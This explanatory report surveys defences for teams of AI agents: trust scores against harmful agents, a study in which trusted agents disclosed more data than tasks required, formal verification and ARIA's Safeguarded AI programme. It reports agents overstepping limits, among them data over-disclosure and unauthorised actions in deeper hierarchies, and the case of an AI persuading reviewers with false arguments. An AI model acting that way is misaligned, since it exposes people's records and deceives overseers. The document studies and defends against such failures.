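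Feng and Pan tested teams of eight agents, three of them harmful, on six sets of exam-style questions. Their detection method classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the questions, although they describe detection as close to 100% within two rounds. It wrongly flagged 8–13% of the honest agents and missed 9–14% of the harmful ones. At those rates, about one team in three would keep a harmful member, and about one in two would lose an honest one. Under the strongest attacks, 83–88% of the teams' final answers were correct, compared with 97–98% without an attack.

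Another drawback of the ranking is that it always excludes the lowest-ranked agents, so a team with no harmful members would lose some honest ones. That loss may be acceptable during an attack, but a hospital team would probably face attacks on very few working days.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the beta formula. Each agent starts with a score of 1, and bad outcomes count much more than good ones. A small model screens every instruction between agents. If an instruction looks doubtful, a jury of other agents votes on it, with each vote weighted by the juror's trust score and stated confidence. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 loses its connections, and a copy with an empty memory takes its place.

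The tests covered programming tasks in four frameworks with five language models:

| Method | Attacks blocked | Normal tasks completed | Normal tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Remove an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

A rival defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7% of attacks. A version without evolving trust scores still blocked about 80% on average, so most of DynaTrust's success came from the screening and the jury. Adding the scores raised the average to 92% and cut false alarms by more than half. This useful gain comes from tolerating an agent's occasional error instead of removing the agent at once.

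The same tolerance lets a harmful agent stay longer. In an example with 100 turns and 20 attacks, the agent's score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34, recovered partly each time, and fell below 0.3 only at turn 69. The jury could block individual instructions in the meantime, but any it missed would have gone through, and in a payment system one could be enough to cause harm. Replacing the agent with a copy helps only if the fault was in its memory, because a copy that runs on the same faulty model has the same fault. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes most jurors are honest and that voting adds delay and cost.

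A single score can also mix up different qualities. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cooperates well but has begun to confidently state falsehoods. If it scores 0.98 for cooperation and 0.30 for factual reliability, the average of 0.64 looks acceptable. The paper proposes five separate scores and a combined score that stays close to the lowest of them. The agent receives short-lived permissions, which lapse as soon as a relevant score falls too low.

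They also calculate where such a score settles if each bad outcome counts ω times as much as a good one. For an agent that succeeds with probability ρ, it approaches

ρ/(ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ω = 3, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and one that succeeds 60% of the time settles at 0.33. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the second agent, even though it fails four tasks in ten. The threshold must therefore be based on the error rate the task can tolerate. Nipu and colleagues tested their method only in a numerical simulation and assumed that reliable enough checks exist for each quality. Building a check for factual reliability is the hardest part in practice.

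None of these three studies tested its scores in a working hospital, bank or grid control room. SentinelNet came closest by using medical exam questions, on which it reached its best detection rate, 92.1%. But exam questions have known answers, and the agents used no tools or patient records. DynaTrust's programming tasks also came with tests to check the code. Trust scores are easiest to maintain when answers can be checked right away, but a clinic or bank often learns only later, if at all, whether an agent was right.

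### More trust and more exposure

A high score can create a risk of its own, because agents may tell a trusted colleague more than it needs to know. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,488 exchanges in 19 invented situations. In one kind of exchange, a project manager's agent asks for the cost of a team's salaries, and the agent that holds the personnel data should reveal only the total. The researchers set the level of trust between the agents and measured how often the second agent revealed more than the task required:

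| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this increase in disclosure at high trust follows from the design, because the trust setting controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. The differences between models are more informative, since the same change in trust setting had almost twice the effect on Llama as on GPT.

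Xu, Qi and colleagues also report that the agents completed more tasks at higher trust, but the evidence is weak because their success figures for Llama repeat its disclosure figures. The claim is still plausible, since an agent that refuses too many requests delays other agents' work. In *MasDrift*, the deeper hierarchies likewise completed more tasks and took more unauthorised actions.

Two defences reduced the disclosures at high trust. Dividing the sensitive data among several agents lowered Llama's rate from 71% to 38%, and adding a guardian agent that checked replies before they went out lowered it to 36%. At low trust, however, both defences raised the rate, from 5% to 15% with divided data and to 9% with the guardian. The researchers attribute the increase with divided data to the additional messages between the agents, some of which their strict measure counted as slight disclosures.

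The situations included ordinary companies, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony, but no hospital, bank or power grid. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by using trust scores only to decide how carefully to check what another agent reports. That agent's task would determine which records it may open, so an agent that schedules appointments would never see a psychiatric history, even with a trust score of 0.99.

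## Proving that a system of agents keeps its limits

A trust score summarises an agent's past actions, but an agent with a clean record may still act badly next. Formal verification aims for a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a written property in every situation the model allows. The model describes the states the system can be in and the steps between them.

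The two trading agents share a $10 million limit and have already used $8 million. Each agent checks the total and then sends a $2 million order if it fits. These four steps can happen in six sequences. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the second agent finds the limit used up. In the other four, both agents check before either sends, and the total reaches $12 million. A tester might run the agents for a week without hitting one of those four. A model checker, which is a program that explores every possible run of a model, would find one immediately and list its steps. If the designers change the check so that it also reserves the money, the model checker can confirm that no sequence breaks the limit.

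*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with several others. In theorem proving, a person builds a logical proof and a program checks every step. It can handle very large systems, but it requires the most expertise, and a failed proof provides no example of what went wrong. Run-time verification checks the written property while the system operates. It needs no model of the whole system, but it may detect a violation only after the harm has occurred.

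### Ten agents with ten states each

One agent with ten states is trivial to check. Ten such agents have up to ten billion joint states, because each state of one agent can occur with every combination of the others. A computer that checks a million states a second would need almost three hours to check them all. With twenty agents, it would need about three million years. Engineers call this growth state explosion. Ten states is also very few, since an agent that stores a single dose in whole milligrams from 0 to 999 already has a thousand.

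Modern tools reduce the problem by using formulas that each cover a huge set of states. Engineers have used model checkers to verify full-scale communication protocols and air traffic control systems, but Fisher and colleagues note that it is still easy to write a model too large to check.

Sometimes an invariant avoids the explosion. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. For the trading agents, the invariant could be that filled and reserved orders total at most $10 million. The check approves a reservation only if it keeps the total within that limit, so no step can make the statement false. The proof is the same for two agents or ten thousand. In larger systems, finding a suitable invariant can take an expert months.

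Nobody can usefully list the states of a language model. A verifier can instead assume that the model might output anything, and prove that the code around it still enforces the limit. This works for the clinic's prescription gate and the trading limit, but not for the quality of an agent's advice.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues proposed dividing an autonomous system into three layers, so that each could have the kind of verification that suits it. For an uncrewed aircraft, the layers look like this:

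| Layer | Task | What verification can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Hold course and height, like an autopilot | Proofs of stability, and model checking of simplified models |
| Rules | Follow the rules of the air | Model checking, theorem proving, automated search for bugs, and run-time checks |
| Principles | Decide when to break a rule, for example by entering forbidden airspace to avoid crashing into a town | Model checking of agents with explicit goals and beliefs, and run-time monitors |

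The rules layer is the easiest to verify because the required behaviour is already written down. Researchers have verified an aircraft's decision-making agent against part of the rules of the air. In the principles layer, a verifier may also need to know why an agent acted. For example, a car that speeds to avoid an accident differs from one that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in its memory. Verifiers can check these reasons if programmers wrote the agent's goals and beliefs as separate items in its code. Checking reasons is the most ambitious part of the framework, and it cannot be applied to a language-model agent, which has no such items.

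Fisher and colleagues suggest working out what to verify by starting from the licence that a human needs for the same job, then adding the abilities that examiners take for granted. Flying tests, for example, don't check whether a pilot would notice that a wing had come off. They also warn that a system can satisfy a badly written requirement in a useless way. Air traffic software could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft, so the requirement has to include a minimum amount of traffic. The requirement that the clinic's gate never renew an unlisted drug has the same weakness, because a gate that rejects every request would satisfy it.

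Proving how a trading program will affect the market requires a precise model of that market, including competitors' secret programs. For this reason, a firm could not have proved in 2010 that a large automated sale would not set off a crash. A firm can still prove that its own program respects a position limit, because the limit does not depend on what competitors do.

### Promises that depend on other promises

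Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to verify agents one at a time. The verifier shows that each agent meets a guarantee, provided that its surroundings meet certain guarantees of their own, and then combines these results.

Suppose a record agent passes a patient's current dose to a dosing agent. The dosing agent promises never to recommend more than the maximum dose, provided that the figures it receives are in milligrams. The record agent promises to send only milligrams. Together they never recommend more than the maximum. In general, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "component M guarantees G if its surroundings satisfy A". The rule is:

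if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

Here "true" means that the component needs no assumption, and ∥ means that the two components run together.

Checking each agent separately can greatly reduce the number of combinations to check. If each of ten agents has ten states and the description of its surroundings has five, each check covers at most 50 combinations. The ten checks together cover at most 500, while checking the whole system at once could involve up to ten billion. The main difficulty is finding assumptions that are strong enough to support each agent's guarantee but weak enough for the other agents to satisfy.

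Circular promises do not prove that a system is safe. Suppose a drafting agent promises safe prescriptions if the reviewing agent checks for drug interactions, and the reviewing agent promises safe prescriptions if the drafting agent has checked. Both promises can be true while neither agent checks anything, because "A if B" and "B if A" do not imply that either A or B is true.

Two agents can rely on each other's promises without circular reasoning if each promise depends only on what happened at earlier steps. Suppose both agents start within their limits, and each promises to stay within its limit at the next step if the other has stayed within its own at every step so far. If both keep their promises, neither can be the first to exceed its limit, nor can both first exceed their limits at the same step, because each will have stayed within its limit until then. This argument works for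 promises that something bad will never happen, but not for promises that something good will eventually happen. If each agent promises to approve a payment once the other has approved it, both can wait forever without breaking a promise.

### A three-layer proposal for language-model agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) adapts assume-guarantee reasoning to agents that run on language models. Each layer meets its guarantee with some probability, and the next layer assumes that guarantee. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., bring water to residents who need it, and disturb nobody during rest periods. A language model turns the request into a plan.

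- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot is certified for the current conditions. A medical procedure is under way in Room 15, so it blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so it sets a speed limit.
- The functional layer controls the movements themselves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and it limits the force of the arm.

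They argue that one layer of checks is not enough because the information needed to judge safety becomes available at different times. The same plan can be safe on a day when Room 15 is free and unsafe on a day when it is closed, so checking the plan alone cannot determine whether it is safe. Even on the same day, a resident may or may not step in front of the robot. But a check that waits for all this information comes too late to stop a forbidden plan from starting, and many physical actions cannot be undone.

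This argument is convincing against a filter that reads only the plan, but less so as proof that an agent needs exactly three layers. Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that checks at three different times as three hidden layers, so their definition rules out most counterexamples. They also give a better, practical reason for separating the layers, which is that outsiders can then measure how often each one fails.

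The paper contains no experiment. It assumes that the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, figures loosely based on other studies. The failure probabilities add up to 0.23, so the robot is safe in at least 77% of cases. The paper also gives a formula meant to raise that minimum by adding back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. The formula gives 83.0%, but the paper's exact calculation from the same figures gives 82.6%, and a minimum cannot exceed the exact value. The formula is wrong because it counts cases in which all three layers fail as safe. The simpler minimum of 77% is still valid.

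The proposal also covers only a single agent. In a team of agents, a message from another agent can mislead the planner without containing any forbidden instruction. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person, but they do not specify its design.

### Three promises and a target of one in 100,000

Suppose three promises each fail in at most one case in 1,000. The chance that at least one fails is at most

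0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003.

This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, because adding the probabilities counts any overlap more than once. The chance of at least one failure can reach 0.003 if the failures never coincide, but it is at most 0.002997 if they are independent and at most 0.001 if they always coincide.

A hospital that tolerates one failure in 100,000 cases needs a failure rate 300 times lower than 0.003. If the three promises share that allowance equally, each may fail once in 300,000 cases. By the rule of three, showing this takes 900,000 failure-free trials per promise, or 2.7 million in all. Testing the whole system directly would take 300,000. Splitting a system into promises therefore increases the number of trials needed, unless proofs can replace some of the tests. If two of the promises have proofs, the third can use the whole allowance, and 300,000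 trials are enough. This calculation treats the proofs as certain, although their assumptions may be false.

A very low rate of harm is easier to support with tests if two things have to go wrong before anyone is harmed. Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action in at most one case in 100, and a checker misses at most one in 1,000 of those proposals. Multiplying the two rates shows that an unsafe proposal gets past the checker in at most one case in 100,000. The agent and the checker don't have to fail independently for this to hold, because the second rate applies specifically to the agent's own unsafe proposals. To support the two rates, testers need about 300 ordinary cases in which the agent proposes nothing unsafe and about 3,000 unsafe proposals, all of which the checker catches. Testers would have to invent most of the 3,000, and the invented proposals may not resemble the agent's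 real mistakes.

A calculation can sometimes replace trials. A probabilistic model checker takes a model in which each step has a probability and computes the chance of reaching a bad state, even when that chance is very small. Someone still has to measure or estimate the probability of each step. If the model assumes a database fails once in 10,000 requests and the real one fails once in 1,000, the calculated risk may be ten times too low.

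Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that language models make estimates harder. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a run of 50 steps can't be treated as 50 independent trials. Layers that share a language model can fail together, and changing the model makes the old estimates obsolete.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to produce quantitative guarantees for AI in practical use through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper" system that would let powerful AI act in safety-critical settings only with mathematical guarantees. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, listed energy systems and infectious disease among the possible applications.

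| Part | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Languages for describing systems, and software for checking proofs | Expanded |
| Machine learning | £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| Applications, phase one | £5.4 million for about ten teams | Nine teams funded, with their projects continuing to the planned end |
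| Applications, phase two | £8.4 million for the next stage | Dropped in favour of cybersecurity |

ARIA's call for proposals (2024) sets out the two application budgets, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of teams funded. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects on theory, including one on the formal certification of AI agents.

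The programme changed direction because AI improved faster than its director at the time, David Dalrymple, had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably soon arrive anyway. His successor, Ammann, added in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with eight projects sharing £22 million, and is due to end in late 2027.

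The work on health has been preparatory so far. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and is developing products with industrial partners. The page lists no energy or health system in use with a quantitative guarantee, and Ammann includes energy management and medical devices among the applications to attempt as the tools mature. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software is much easier to model exactly than a patient or a power grid, but for the same reason, success there would be limited evidence that the method works for hospitals and grids.

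### Proofs cover only what someone wrote down

The main objection to relying on proof is that it covers only the written specification and the model of the world. A proof that a dosing agent never exceeds the maximum dose does not rule out giving the drug to a patient who should not take it at all. A proof about a voltage controller depends on an up-to-date grid model.

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) shows why it is hard to write complete specifications in these fields. Much medical expertise has never existed as explicit rules, and experts disagree about details. Engineers can specify each agent in a group in the usual way, but the behaviour that matters may arise only from how the agents interact.

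ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use. It calls for an independent team to attack each verified system in every eight-week development cycle. The revised plan also proposes that people focus their own checking on specifications and assumptions, and that monitors compare incoming observations with the model during operation.

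I think this reply is good when the assumptions can be measured. A monitor can detect that the voltage is 0.01 higher than the model predicted, and the grid company can switch to a simpler controller. The reply is weaker when a requirement is missing. If nobody wrote that the system must ask about allergies, no measurement will contradict the model. The attacking team might find the gap, but its work is a form of testing and can also miss things.

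Proof has worked well in practice, within its limits. Engineers have proved the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system. In an earlier American programme, verified components that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. But verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years.

### What AI changes

AI is quickly making such proofs easier to produce. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models were given 12,504 formal specifications and had to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. They succeeded in 82% of tasks in the easiest of three programming languages and 27% in the hardest. Models have since become much better at machine-checked proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small, fixed program can check every step. The AI might persuade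 a human reviewer with a false argument, but the checker would reject it.

This helps with state explosion, because an AI can search for the invariants and assumptions that used to take experts months to find. It may also help with learned controllers, whose behaviour is too complicated to prove safe directly. Ammann describes training a second neural network as a certificate. One kind of certificate assigns a number to every state of the system. If the number starts below 1, can never rise, and is above 1 in every dangerous state, the system can never reach a dangerous state. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check. For a voltage controller, the check would still rely on the grid model.

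If proofs took little effort, updates would also be less of a problem. When a drug database changes its format, an AI could try overnight to prove again that the dosing agent keeps its limits, and the clinic would learn of a failed attempt before putting the agent back into use.

AI helps less with deciding what to prove. A mathematical conjecture has an agreed statement before anyone tries to prove it, but there is no agreed definition of a safe prescription renewal. An AI can draft a specification, but if it also writes the proof, it may choose a weak specification that is easy to satisfy, like the gate that rejects every request. Someone who understands the work therefore has to read what the AI has proved. The specification for the clinic's gate is a single sentence, but a rule that no renewal may harm the patient would be far longer, and applying it could require a kidney test result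 that the system doesn't have.
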